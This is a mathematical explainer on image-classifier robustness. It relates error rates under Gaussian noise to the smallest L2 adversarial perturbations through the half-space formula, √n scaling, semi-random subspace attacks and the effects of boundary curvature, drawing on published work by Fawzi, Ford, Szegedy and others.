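# How a classifier's errors under Gaussian noise relate to its smallest L2 adversarial perturbations

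## Random noise, worst-case perturbations and the error set

An image classifier, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers have two ways to test whether a classifier still labels a picture correctly after it changes slightly. In one, they add random noise to the pixels and count how often the label is wrong. In the other, they search for the smallest change that makes the label wrong. A change chosen to cause an error is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example.

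Random noise and adversarial perturbations are both usually measured by their L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. By this measure, a classifier can withstand random noise much larger than the smallest chosen perturbation that makes it fail. For example, it can correctly classify 99 of every 100 noisy copies of a small colour picture, with noise of length about 5.5, and still fail under a chosen perturbation of length 0.23. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates these illustrative figures for a classifier with a flat decision boundary (the surface on which the answer switches from one label to another). Real networks show similar gaps. For one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the network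 tested in the paper withstood nearly all random noise of length 2.22 but failed under a chosen perturbation of length 0.159. For a larger photograph from the ImageNet collection, the two lengths were about 31 and 0.189. After training on noise of length about 5.5, one CIFAR-10 network had an error rate below 0.1% under such noise on about 60% of the test images.

The discrepancy has been known since adversarial perturbations were first studied. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported it for a small network that classified 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Random noise of length 2.8 caused no errors, and noise of length 8.4 caused errors on 5% of the images, but adversarial perturbations with an average length of 1.6 reduced accuracy to zero. (These lengths are the paper's per-pixel figures multiplied by 28, the square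 root of the 784 pixels.) Networks have improved for more than a decade since then, but the problem remains. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 51% under adversarial perturbations of length 0.1 and to 2% at length 0.25. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over such an image, shifts each pixel value by about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

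Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as pockets of very low probability, scattered through the space of possible images, which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) instead attributed them to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. This suggests a different geometry, because a linear classifier has a flat boundary and its errors fill one large region on the far side of it. Choosing between these accounts, or finding one in between, requires looking at all the errors around an image together.

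### The error set and its two measures

For an image x₀ with a known correct label, the error set E consists of all inputs near x₀ to which the classifier assigns a label other than the correct one for x₀. Each image has its own error set, which is a region in a space with one dimension for every pixel value.

Testing with random noise measures how much of the noise lands in this region. Gaussian noise adds to every coordinate of x₀ an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The noise error rate is the probability that the result is an error:

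μ = P[x₀ + z ∈ E], with z drawn from N(0, σ²I).

An adversarial search instead looks for the distance from x₀ to the nearest error, d(x₀, E), which is the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that takes x₀ into E. If the classifier gets x₀ itself wrong, this distance is zero.

μ is a probability, a kind of weighted volume of the error set E, while d(x₀, E) depends only on the set's closest point to x₀. Neither determines the other without some knowledge of the shape of E. Suppose σ is 0.1, the images are of CIFAR-10 size and μ is 1%. If E is everything beyond a flat boundary, the nearest error lies at distance 0.23. If E is everything outside a ball centred on x₀, the nearest error lies at distance about 5.7, the radius at which 1% of the noisy images fall outside the ball. Adding a very thin spike to either set, reaching almost to x₀, would hardly change μ but would bring the distance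 close to zero. Any theorem or measurement that relates the noise error rate to the distance of the nearest error must therefore either restrict the shape of E or not apply to x₀ individually.

Definitions vary slightly between papers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, count any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. For a correctly classified image, this is the same as counting errors. They also fix a tolerable rate of changed answers, 1% in their experiments, and look for the largest random perturbation that stays within it, rather than fixing the noise level and measuring the rate. Ford and colleagues similarly look for the σ at which an image's error rate reaches 1%.

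### How long Gaussian noise is, and where it points

Here, n is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has n = 150,528.

The squared length of a Gaussian perturbation is a sum of n independent squares, each with average σ². The sum averages nσ², and its relative fluctuations are tiny because n is large. The length therefore stays close to σ√n, the typical noise length, with a standard deviation of roughly σ/√2 however large n is. At σ = 0.1, the typical length is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image and 38.8 for the larger image, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 in both cases. Noisy copies of an image thus lie in a thin shell around it. The Gaussian density is highest at the image itself, but in thousands of dimensions there is so little volume near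 the centre that almost no samples land there.

The direction of the noise matters even more for the puzzle. Along any direction fixed in advance, such as the one from x₀ to its nearest error, the noise component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, regardless of n. The whole perturbation has length about σ√n, so the cosine of the angle between the two is around 1/√n in size. For CIFAR-10 that is about 1/55, or an angle of some 89 degrees. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) also builds on this result for random directions. The 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues proves that a random direction has a cosine of at least τ with a fixed one with probability at most 2exp(−τ²n/2). For n = 3,072 and τ = 0.1, this is less than one in two million.

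This makes the opening figures much less strange. The noise has length 5.5 and the chosen perturbation only 0.23, but the noise typically moves the image by only 0.1 along the direction of that perturbation, and half the time it moves the image away from the boundary. The rest of the noise is spread over thousands of other directions, where movement can bring the image closer to an error only if the boundary curves.

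The standard normal distribution function, Φ(t), is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the threshold. Half of all draws fall below zero, so Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, and one draw in a hundred falls below −2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. The distance to a flat boundary with noise error rate μ is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where the minus sign makes the distance positive because Φ⁻¹ is negative for probabilities under one half.

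### Does noise leave the true label alone?

All of this assumes that a perturbed image of a frog still shows a frog. Ford and colleagues state this assumption and note that studies of random corruptions commonly make it. It seems safe enough for the small perturbations that attacks produce. Ford and colleagues altered ImageNet images to minimize a standard measure of visual similarity within a given L2 norm, and the results still looked almost the same as the originals when the norm was below 5.

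Errors are harder to define when the noise is strong. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with σ = 1, which has a typical L2 length of 28, to MNIST digits and described the results as hardly readable. Accuracy was still 51%. The other 49% may not all be mistakes, because some of those images may no longer have a right answer. Counting them all as errors makes μ too large, and the overestimate grows with σ.

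The length of a perturbation does not by itself show whether it has changed the subject of an image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard trained a linear classifier to separate aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, after scaling every image to length 1. The nearest image of the opposite class was on average 0.39 away, so a perturbation of that length can turn an aeroplane into an actual car. Random noise more than twice as long has almost no component towards any particular car, and the classifier's output stayed the same for at least 99% of random perturbations up to an average length of 0.94. The adversarial perturbations that changed its output had an average length of 0.04. This is about a tenth of the distance to a real image of the other class, so a change of subject is a poor explanation for the changed output.

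### Attacks find an error, perhaps not the nearest

The noise error rate is easy to estimate by drawing noisy copies, running the classifier on them and counting the mistakes. With 1,000 copies and a true rate of 1%, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. The same method works for very small rates but needs many more copies.

No comparable method exists for the distance. Finding a neural network's nearest error exactly is NP-hard, as Ford and colleagues point out, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. In practice researchers run an attack, commonly projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near the image and computes how the network's loss (the quantity that training reduces) depends on each pixel value. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step goes beyond a set maximum distance from the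 image, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted point. After many repetitions it has often reached an error.

Any error that PGD finds belongs to E, so the length of its perturbation is an upper bound on the true distance, which may well be smaller. For the ImageNet photograph of a panda mentioned above, Ford and colleagues first ran a targeted attack, which aims at a particular wrong label, and found an error at distance 0.189. When they allowed any wrong label, the attack found one at 0.024, almost eight times closer. Paiton and colleagues use a different optimiser and also describe their distances as an "empirical upper bound". An attack that finds no error is even weaker evidence about the true distance, since several published defences merely flattened the gradients that attacks follow, without removing the errors.

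Sampling error can make an estimate of μ too high or too low, but an attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error. If a network's measured distance is larger than expected from its error rate under noise, the network may be that robust, or the attack may have been too weak.

### Two ways to train against errors

Training can lower μ or move the nearest error further away. One method directly targets the first aim and another the second, but Ford and colleagues found that each method changes both μ and the distance to the nearest error.

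Gaussian augmentation adds fresh Gaussian noise to the training images and keeps their original labels. Ford and colleagues pick the noise level at random between zero and a chosen maximum, so the network trains on both faint and strong noise.

Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to find perturbations within a length limit that raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the perturbed images with their original labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form in 2013, mixing a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a much faster way to generate the examples.

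## The exact relation for a flat boundary

If a classifier's boundary is flat and σ is known, either measure determines the other. The formula already given for the distance, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), takes a few lines to derive.

Take a classifier with two classes that labels x₀ correctly, and suppose its boundary is a hyperplane at distance d from x₀. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from x₀ straight at the boundary, which is the boundary's normal. A perturbation r reaches the boundary exactly when its component along u is at least d, so the error set is a half-space:

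E = {x₀ + r : u·r ≥ d}.

The shortest perturbation in this set is d·u, of length d, because no vector is shorter than its own component along u.

Now let the perturbation be Gaussian noise z. Its component along the normal is u·z = u₁z₁ + … + uₙzₙ, a weighted sum of n independent normal variables. A sum of this kind is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²). The squares of u's coordinates add up to 1, so the variance is just σ². The noise also moves the image in n − 1 other directions, but all of them run parallel to the boundary and can neither cause an error nor prevent one. Therefore

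μ = P[u·z ≥ d] = Φ(−d/σ),

and applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives the half-space prediction,

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The relation does not depend on the dimension n. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the distance d also equals |w·x₀ + b|/‖w‖, so the weights give both d and μ without noise samples or an attack.

Engineers have used the same relation for decades, mostly to compute the probability from the distance. To estimate how likely a structure is to fail under uncertain loads, they rescale the uncertain quantities to standard normal variables, find the nearest combination that causes failure, and treat the failure surface as flat there. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) gives the resulting failure probability as Φ(−β), where β is the distance to that point. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) credits the distance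 index to Hasofer and Lind (1974) and gives an example where β = 2.74 yields a failure probability of 0.307%. It also warns that the method loses accuracy when the failure surface curves strongly near the nearest point. Neural networks have the same problem when their decision boundaries curve strongly.

### What a lower error rate buys

At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error, as in the opening example, while the noise typically has length 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. Ford and colleagues point out that in three dimensions the same noise has a typical length of only 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.17, so the nearest error is farther away than most noisy points.

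The table applies the formula to other error rates at the same noise level. The last column divides the typical noise length for a CIFAR-10 image by the distance.

| Noise error rate μ | −Φ⁻¹(μ) | Distance to the nearest error (σ = 0.1) | Typical noise length ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 0.48 | 12 |
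| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 0.60 | 9 |

When the error rate falls from 1% to one in a billion, a factor of ten million, the distance grows only 2.6 times. The normal distribution's tail probability beyond distance d shrinks roughly like exp(−d²/2σ²), so the distance grows only like σ√(2 ln(1/μ)). Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 requires the error rate to fall from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

Resisting stronger noise increases the distance more effectively, because at a fixed error rate d is proportional to σ. A classifier that keeps its error rate at 1% while σ doubles has twice the distance. Even so, large distances require extremely low error rates. Ford and colleagues remark that at σ = 0.6, noise strong enough to obscure much of a picture, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. Their altered ImageNet images still looked almost the same at distances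 below 5. The formula itself gives an error rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and either rate is too low to confirm by counting mistakes on noisy copies.

Because of this slow growth, a rough estimate of μ is good enough in practice. If the true error rate is 1% and an estimate from 1,000 noisy copies falls between 0.7% and 1.3%, the predicted distance at σ = 0.1 ranges only from 0.25 to 0.22. If none of the copies produces an error, however, the sample gives only a lower bound on the predicted distance.

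If the boundary is flat, the error rate at one noise level also determines the rate at every other level, since d stays the same while σ changes. An image with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 must have a rate of about 12% at σ = 0.2 and 41% at σ = 1. The rate approaches 50% as the noise grows but never exceeds it, because at least half of all noise moves the image away from the boundary or along it. We can therefore check for flatness without an adversarial attack: if a correctly labelled image has an error rate above 50%, its error set cannot be a half-space.

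### More than two classes, and other noise

For a linear classifier with ten classes, the error set E is a union of nine half-spaces, because a flat boundary separates the correct class from each of the nine others and crossing any of them is an error. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive the exact error rate for this case. Adding the probabilities of crossing each boundary would double-count noise that crosses two of them. Their formula avoids this by using the joint distribution of the nine noise components, whose correlations depend on the angles between the boundaries. They found that the boundaries are far from perpendicular in practice, so the double counting matters.

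The size of the effect is easy to bound without the full formula. If d is the distance to the nearest of the nine boundaries, the total error rate is at least Φ(−d/σ), the rate from that boundary alone, and at most nine times that. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is therefore at a distance between 0.23 and 0.31. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the upper limit rises to 0.43. The half-space prediction is the smallest distance to the nearest error that a linear classifier can have at a given error rate. A network whose nearest error is somewhat farther away than predicted may have several nearly flat boundaries around the image.

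Han and colleagues show that the same formula also holds in the limit of high dimension for any noise with independent coordinates, under a technical condition that prevents a few coordinates from dominating the component along the normal. That component is then a sum of many small contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The approximation is least reliable for very small error rates, which depend on the far tail. For Gaussian noise with unequal variance across directions, the standard deviation along the normal replaces σ, and the corresponding factor appears in the bounds that *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves for linear classifiers.

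### The √n ratio

Dividing the typical noise length by the half-space prediction removes σ:

σ√n / d = √n / |Φ⁻¹(μ)|.

At a fixed error rate, random noise is therefore longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √n. For an error rate of μ = 1%, the factor is √n/2.33, which is 24 for a CIFAR-10 image and 167 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

The statement goes back to the 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues, who proved a version of it for random perturbations of one exact length rather than for Gaussian noise. Let η be the length of the largest random perturbation that stays within their tolerable rate of changed answers, ε. A perturbation of length η crosses the boundary when the cosine of its angle with the normal is at least d/η. The probability of that is at most 2exp(−d²n/2η²), by the bound on random directions that they use throughout. Setting this equal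 to ε and solving for η gives the lower bound

η ≥ √n · d / √(2 ln(2/ε)).

A matching lower bound on the same probability gives an upper limit on η that also grows like √n. For ε = 1% and n = 3,072, the two bounds place η between 17 and 38 times d. The Gaussian formula's factor of 24 falls inside that range, as expected, because Gaussian noise has nearly constant length here and so behaves almost like noise of fixed length.

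They also measured both lengths for linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as possible. On MNIST images of the digits 4 and 5, scaled to length 1, the smallest adversarial perturbations averaged 0.08, and the random perturbations that changed 1% of answers averaged 0.97. The ratio is 12.1, against a predicted 28/2.33 = 12.0. For their images of aeroplanes and cars, the ratio is 23.5, against a predicted 23.8. Agreement was almost guaranteed for a linear classifier, though its closeness is partly luck because the adversarial lengths are rounded to two decimals. More interestingly, support vector machines with curved boundaries, given by polynomials of degree 2 and 3, had ratios of 11.3 and 10.5 on the same digits, only slightly below the value for a flat boundary.

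### Semi-random noise

In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues define a case between random noise and adversarial perturbations, which they call semi-random noise. An adversary finds the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer within a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. The adversary is unrestricted when m = n. When m = 1, the direction is random and the adversary can choose only how far to move along it, forwards or backwards.

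For a flat boundary the answer again follows from the normal u. An adversary confined to a subspace does best to move along the projection of u onto it, that is, the part of u that lies within the subspace. If this projection has length p, each unit of movement brings the image closer to the boundary by p, so the adversary needs a perturbation of length d/p. In a random m-dimensional subspace, p² averages m/n, since each of the n dimensions holds an equal share of u's squared length on average. The smallest semi-random perturbation therefore has length of about

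√(n/m) · d.

Theorem 1 of the paper turns this into upper and lower bounds that hold with high probability. For a single boundary and m ≥ 250, the true length is within about 13% of √(n/m)·d in at least 90% of random subspaces. The guarantee weakens with more classes because the bounds must cover several boundaries at once. For ten classes, a 95% guarantee at m = 250 allows lengths from 0.86 to 1.20 times the estimate. Relative to the estimate, the bounds do not depend on n.

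At m = 1 the bounds have to be very wide, because a single random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary, and the image then has to move extremely far in that direction to reach it. Half of all random directions need a length of more than about 1.5√n·d. The factor in the Gaussian formula at μ = 1% is smaller, √n/2.33, because it describes the length at which only the 1% of directions with the shortest paths to the boundary reach it.

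Because of the square root, an adversary who controls only a few of the dimensions can still succeed with a fairly short perturbation. If m = 0.01n, the adversary controls 1% of the dimensions and needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the smallest one. For an ImageNet image, 1% is about 1,500 random dimensions out of 150,528. Random noise must be 167 times as long as the smallest perturbation to cause a 1% error rate on the same image. Fawzi and colleagues note that a perturbation 10 times the minimum may still be invisible in a complex picture.

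This matters for attackers who can query a classifier but cannot see its gradients. Many of them search a small subspace to save queries, and the success of such attacks motivated the theory in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). The scaling also appears outside linear models. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues found that success rates of L2 attacks on trained networks are nearly the same across subspace sizes once the length limit is multiplied by √(m/n).

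### Cheap robustness or close errors

Researchers have drawn two different conclusions from this formula. Fawzi and colleagues describe a "blessing of dimensionality", meaning that in high dimension a classifier can withstand large random noise even at images very close to its boundary. Ford and colleagues conclude that even a small error rate under such noise implies an error very close to the image. Both conclusions follow from σ√n/d = √n/|Φ⁻¹(μ)| and differ only in which quantities stay fixed as n grows.

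Suppose first that the distance stays at 0.23 and the noise length at 5.54, while n rises from the size of a CIFAR-10 image to 150,528. The same length of noise spreads over 49 times as many coordinates, so its component along the normal shrinks by a factor of 7. The error rate falls from 1% to less than one in 10⁵⁸. The classifier gains this robustness to noise from the increase in dimension alone.

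The 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues gives a toy example in which the task is to tell square images with one vertical line from those with one horizontal line. All the pixels are also very slightly brighter in the first class and very slightly darker in the second, so a linear classifier that adds up the pixel values gets every image right without using the direction of the line. At 50 × 50 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.002 is enough to flip its answer. Yet it can tolerate random noise with an L2 norm at least 15 times that of this perturbation with an error rate of at most 1%, and this factor grows with the size of the image. Good performance under noise is therefore no evidence that a classifier has learned the feature a person would use.

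*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how much accuracy a model loses by being robust. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, requiring a model to tolerate all but a fixed fraction of random perturbations increases its prediction error by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the model must tolerate every perturbation, some increase remains however large n becomes.

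Ford and colleagues instead take the error rate as given, because tests on noisy images show that it is not zero. If the noise length stays at 5.54 and the error rate at 1%, increasing the dimension to 150,528 brings the nearest error on a flat boundary closer, from 0.23 to 0.033.

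## What curvature does to the relation

The half-space prediction d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is exact for a flat boundary, but neural networks have curved boundaries. In thousands of dimensions, curvature too slight to notice in most pictures of the boundary can put the prediction far off, because the noise vector is so long. At σ = 0.1, noise moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary but about 5.5 parallel to it, and even slight curvature adds up over that distance.

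### A slightly curved boundary

The simplest illustration is a boundary shaped like a shallow bowl. Put the image x₀ at the origin and let the first coordinate, x₁, point straight at the nearest error, which lies at distance d. Write x⊥ for the other n − 1 coordinates, and let the errors be all the points beyond the surface

x₁ = d + (κ/2)‖x⊥‖².

Here κ is the curvature of the boundary at the nearest error, and a ball of radius 1/|κ| fits against the boundary there. As one moves sideways from that point, the boundary bends away from the image if κ is positive and towards it if κ is negative.

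The squared sideways length of Gaussian noise stays very close to nσ². Nearly every noisy copy therefore faces a boundary at distance d + κσ²n/2 instead of d, which gives

μ ≈ Φ(−(d + κσ²n/2)/σ).

When n = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and d = 0.23, the error rate is 1% with κ = 0, as before. With κ = +0.015, the boundary recedes by another 0.23 and the error rate falls to about 2 in a million. With κ = −0.015, the boundary advances by 0.23, which cancels the original distance, and the error rate is about 50%. The nearest error is at distance 0.23 in all three cases, but the half-space predictions are 0.23, 0.46 and roughly zero, respectively.

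A curvature of 0.015 is very small. A ball with that curvature has a radius of 67, which is longer than the diagonal (55) of the cube that holds every possible CIFAR-10 image.

Stronger noise does not reveal the hidden error when κ = +0.015. As σ grows, the distance to the boundary in units of σ (d/σ) shrinks, but the curvature term κσn/2 grows. The error rate therefore peaks near σ = 0.1, at about 2 in a million, and falls to about 4 in a billion at σ = 0.2. With κ = −0.015, the rate at σ = 0.2 is 99.97%, compared with about 12% for the flat boundary.

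A real boundary bends by different amounts in different directions. At each point, it has n − 1 perpendicular principal directions along its surface, each with its own principal curvature. The average shift under noise is σ²/2 times the sum of these curvatures, so the noise error rate depends mainly on their mean. If 200 directions had a curvature of −0.23 and all the others were flat, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would again be about 50%. At the same σ, a single curved direction with a curvature of −1 would shift the boundary by only 0.005.

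### The small-noise limit

Curvature does stop mattering, in one sense, if the noise is weak enough. For a well-behaved error set in a fixed dimension,

σ² ln μ → −d²/2 as σ → 0,

whatever the curvature. "Well-behaved" means that the error set contains small solid balls arbitrarily close to its nearest point, which rules out an infinitely thin spike.

The proof bounds μ between two probabilities. No error is closer than d, so μ is at most the probability that the noise is longer than d. It is at least the probability that the noise lands in a small ball of errors just beyond distance d. As σ shrinks, σ² times the logarithm of the upper bound tends to −d²/2. The same quantity for the lower bound tends to a value that we can bring as close to −d²/2 as we like by choosing a smaller and nearer ball. So σ² log μ also tends to −d²/2, and one could recover the distance to the nearest error from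 error rates alone, given enough samples at low enough noise.

The bowl-shaped boundary shows why this isn't useful in practice. The table gives the error rates and half-space predictions at three noise levels, with the nearest error always at a distance of 0.23.

| σ | μ for κ = +0.015 | μ for κ = 0 | μ for κ = −0.015 | Half-space prediction for κ = +0.015 and −0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 50% | 0.46 and 0.00 |
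| 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03% | 0.29 and 0.17 |
| 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.25 and 0.21 |

At σ = 0.03 the predictions are within about 10% of the true values, but even in the best case we would need close to a trillion noisy copies to see one error.

Curvature has a large effect in this example because the dimension n is high. As σ tends to zero, the curvature changes the error rate by a fixed factor of about 200, up or down. The logarithm of that factor is about κdn/2 = 5.3, and it grows in proportion to n. This curvature term becomes negligible in the limit only because the main term, d²/2σ², eventually becomes much larger. At σ = 0.1 the main term is 2.6, half the size of the curvature term.

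### How flat is flat enough?

Fawzi and colleagues (2016) prove how curved the boundary can be with the flat-boundary results still holding. They define a measure of curvature for the whole boundary by fitting balls against it.

The curvature κ of the boundary between two classes is 1/r, where r is the radius of the largest ball that fits against every point of the boundary from both sides. A ball fits at a point if it touches the boundary there and lies entirely within one class's region. A hyperplane has κ = 0 because balls of any size fit on both sides. A boundary made of well-separated spheres of radius R has κ = 1/R.

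This κ has no sign, and it can be large even where the boundary is locally flat. If a region lies between two parallel flat sheets a distance w apart, any ball inside it has a radius of at most w/2, so κ is at least 2/w. The definition also treats each pair of classes separately. Where the boundaries of two pairs meet, the combined boundary has a sharp corner, even for a linear classifier.

Theorem 2 of the paper extends the estimate for semi-random noise, √(n/m)·d, to curved boundaries. Let L be the true length of the smallest perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace. If

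κd ≤ 0.2m/(ζ₂n),

then with high probability

(1 − 0.625ζ₂κd·n/m)·√ζ₁ ≤ L / (√(n/m)·d) ≤ (1 + 2.25ζ₂κd·n/m)·√ζ₂.

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ come from the theorem for flat boundaries and allow for unluckily oriented subspaces. Both are close to 1 when m is in the hundreds. Corollary 1, which covers many classes, leaves out those whose boundaries are too far away to matter. If the rest meet the same condition, L is between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times the flat estimate.

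The condition takes this form because a perturbation of length √(n/m)·d in a small random subspace runs almost entirely parallel to the boundary. Over that length, a boundary of curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about κ(n/m)d²/2. As a fraction of d, the distance to the boundary, this departure is κd·n/(2m), and the condition keeps it below about a tenth.

To prove the upper bound, Fawzi and colleagues place a ball of radius 1/κ inside the error region so that it touches the boundary at the nearest error. Any perturbation that reaches the ball causes an error, so L is at most the distance to the ball. They take the direction that would be best if the boundary were flat and compare the distances along it to the tangent plane and to the ball. For the lower bound, they use a ball on the image's side of the boundary, inside which no perturbation can cause an error.

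A much looser condition would require more knowledge of the boundary's shape. If that ball is the entire error region, a typical direction in the subspace misses it once κd exceeds about m/(2n), which is only 2.5 times the permitted value when ζ₂ is close to 1.

For purely random noise, m = 1, the condition is extremely strict. Even with ζ₂ set to 1, a CIFAR-10 network needs κd ≤ 0.2/3,072, so the radius of the smallest fitting ball must be at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. If that distance is 0.23, the radius must be over 3,500, more than 60 times the diagonal of the cube of possible images. For a guarantee that holds for 80% of random directions, ζ₂ is actually about 1,090, which raises the required radius to nearly 4 million. The theorem shows that random noise behaves as it would with a flat boundary if the curvature is small enough, but it is hard to imagine a trained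 network that meets this requirement.

### Tests in random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks. For each of 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest adversarial perturbation in the whole input space and the smallest in a random subspace. They divided the subspace perturbation's length by the full-space perturbation's length, multiplied by √(m/n), and averaged the results. This average, β, should be close to 1 if the boundary behaves as if it were flat.

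The experiments used two copies of LeNet, a small early design, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. With a quarter of the dimensions, β was 1.00 or 1.01 for all four. With one dimension in a hundred, it was 1.04 for both VGG networks, 1.05 for LeNet on MNIST and 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10. Individual ratios had standard deviations of 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST and 0.19 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, but only 0.06 and 0.08 for the VGG networks.

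Both lengths come from an attack, but their ratio is more reliable than either length if the attack overshoots by a similar factor in both searches.

This is good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat at the scale of the test, but random noise reaches farther. With m/n = 1/100, the test's perturbations are about 10 times as long as the smallest one. Gaussian noise that causes a 1% error rate on a flat boundary is 24 times as long as the smallest perturbation for a CIFAR-10 image and 167 times as long for an ImageNet image. The effect of constant curvature grows with the square of the sideways distance, so it would be about 6 times as large as in the test for CIFAR-10 and nearly 280 times as large for ImageNet.

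A small deviation in β could accompany a large error in the half-space prediction. With half the curvature used earlier, κ = +0.0075, the bowl-shaped boundary has a β of about 1.10 at m/n = 1/100, the same as LeNet's on CIFAR-10. Its error rate at σ = 0.1 is 0.03% instead of the flat boundary's 1%, and the half-space prediction overstates the distance to the boundary by half. Some of LeNet's deviation comes from the low dimension of the search, since searching only 31 dimensions gives a β of about 1.02 even for a flat boundary.

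Fawzi and colleagues also drew two-dimensional sections of three networks' boundaries, in planes spanned by the direction to the nearest error and a random direction. The boundaries looked almost flat except at junctions between classes. For one of the networks, they estimated the curvature from these curves and found that it met the condition of Corollary 1 for m as small as about 0.001n. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, that is about 150 dimensions, so the boundary would have to be at least 150 times flatter to meet the condition for purely random noise. They acknowledge that this estimate does not measure the κ in the theorem, which depends on the most sharply curved point on the boundary.

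A random section is still informative about noise, because the average curvature along random directions equals the mean of the principal curvatures. But slight curvature is hard to read precisely from a drawing. Drawn to scale, the boundary with κ = +0.015 rises by one unit over 24 units sideways, so a reader could easily mistake it for a straight line.

### Flatness without smoothness

Theorem 2 assumes a smooth boundary, which many networks do not have. Most image classifiers of this period use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at creases. No ball, however small, can reach a crease from its narrower side, so the inscribed-ball definition gives infinite curvature there. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes that the ordinary curvature of such a boundary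 is "everywhere either zero or undefined", and uses an average over sampled points instead.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, by Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, uses a flatness condition instead of curvature. It calls a classifier "locally approximately flat" at an image if the boundary near that image lies between two parallel planes. Both are parallel to a plane through the nearest boundary point, normally the tangent plane. If that point is at distance d from the image, the two planes are at distances (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d. Within a ball of radius η around the image, every point on the image's side of the nearer plane must have the image's label, and every point beyond the farther plane must have a different one. The boundary may bend or crease in any way between the planes.

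If the ball is large enough to contain practically all the noise, the error rate must lie between the rates for the two planes:

Φ(−(1 + γ)d/σ) ≤ μ ≤ Φ(−(1 − γ)d/σ).

The distance to the nearest error is then between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ) times the half-space prediction. With γ = 0.1 and a prediction of 0.23, it is between 0.21 and 0.26. The paper's theorem for Gaussian noise gives simpler but looser bounds. At an error rate of 1%, the theorem bounds the typical noise length between 0.31(1 − γ) and 1.13(1 + γ) times √n·d. The exact factor for a flat boundary is 0.43.

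The bowl-shaped boundary with κ = +0.015 fails this condition. Noise moves a CIFAR-10 image 5.5 sideways, and over that length the boundary shifts by the full distance d, so γ would have to be 1 and the upper limit on the distance would disappear. Reducing γ to 0.1 requires curvature ten times smaller.

Taken literally, the condition also requires the boundary to be flat in directions where noise hardly moves the image. A single direction with a curvature of −1 would violate it, because a point 5.5 away in that direction is far beyond the boundary. Noise moves the image only about 0.1 in any one direction, so this curvature would hardly change the effect of the noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi point out that their results still hold if the condition is met only with high probability, and this weaker version is the relevant one for random noise.

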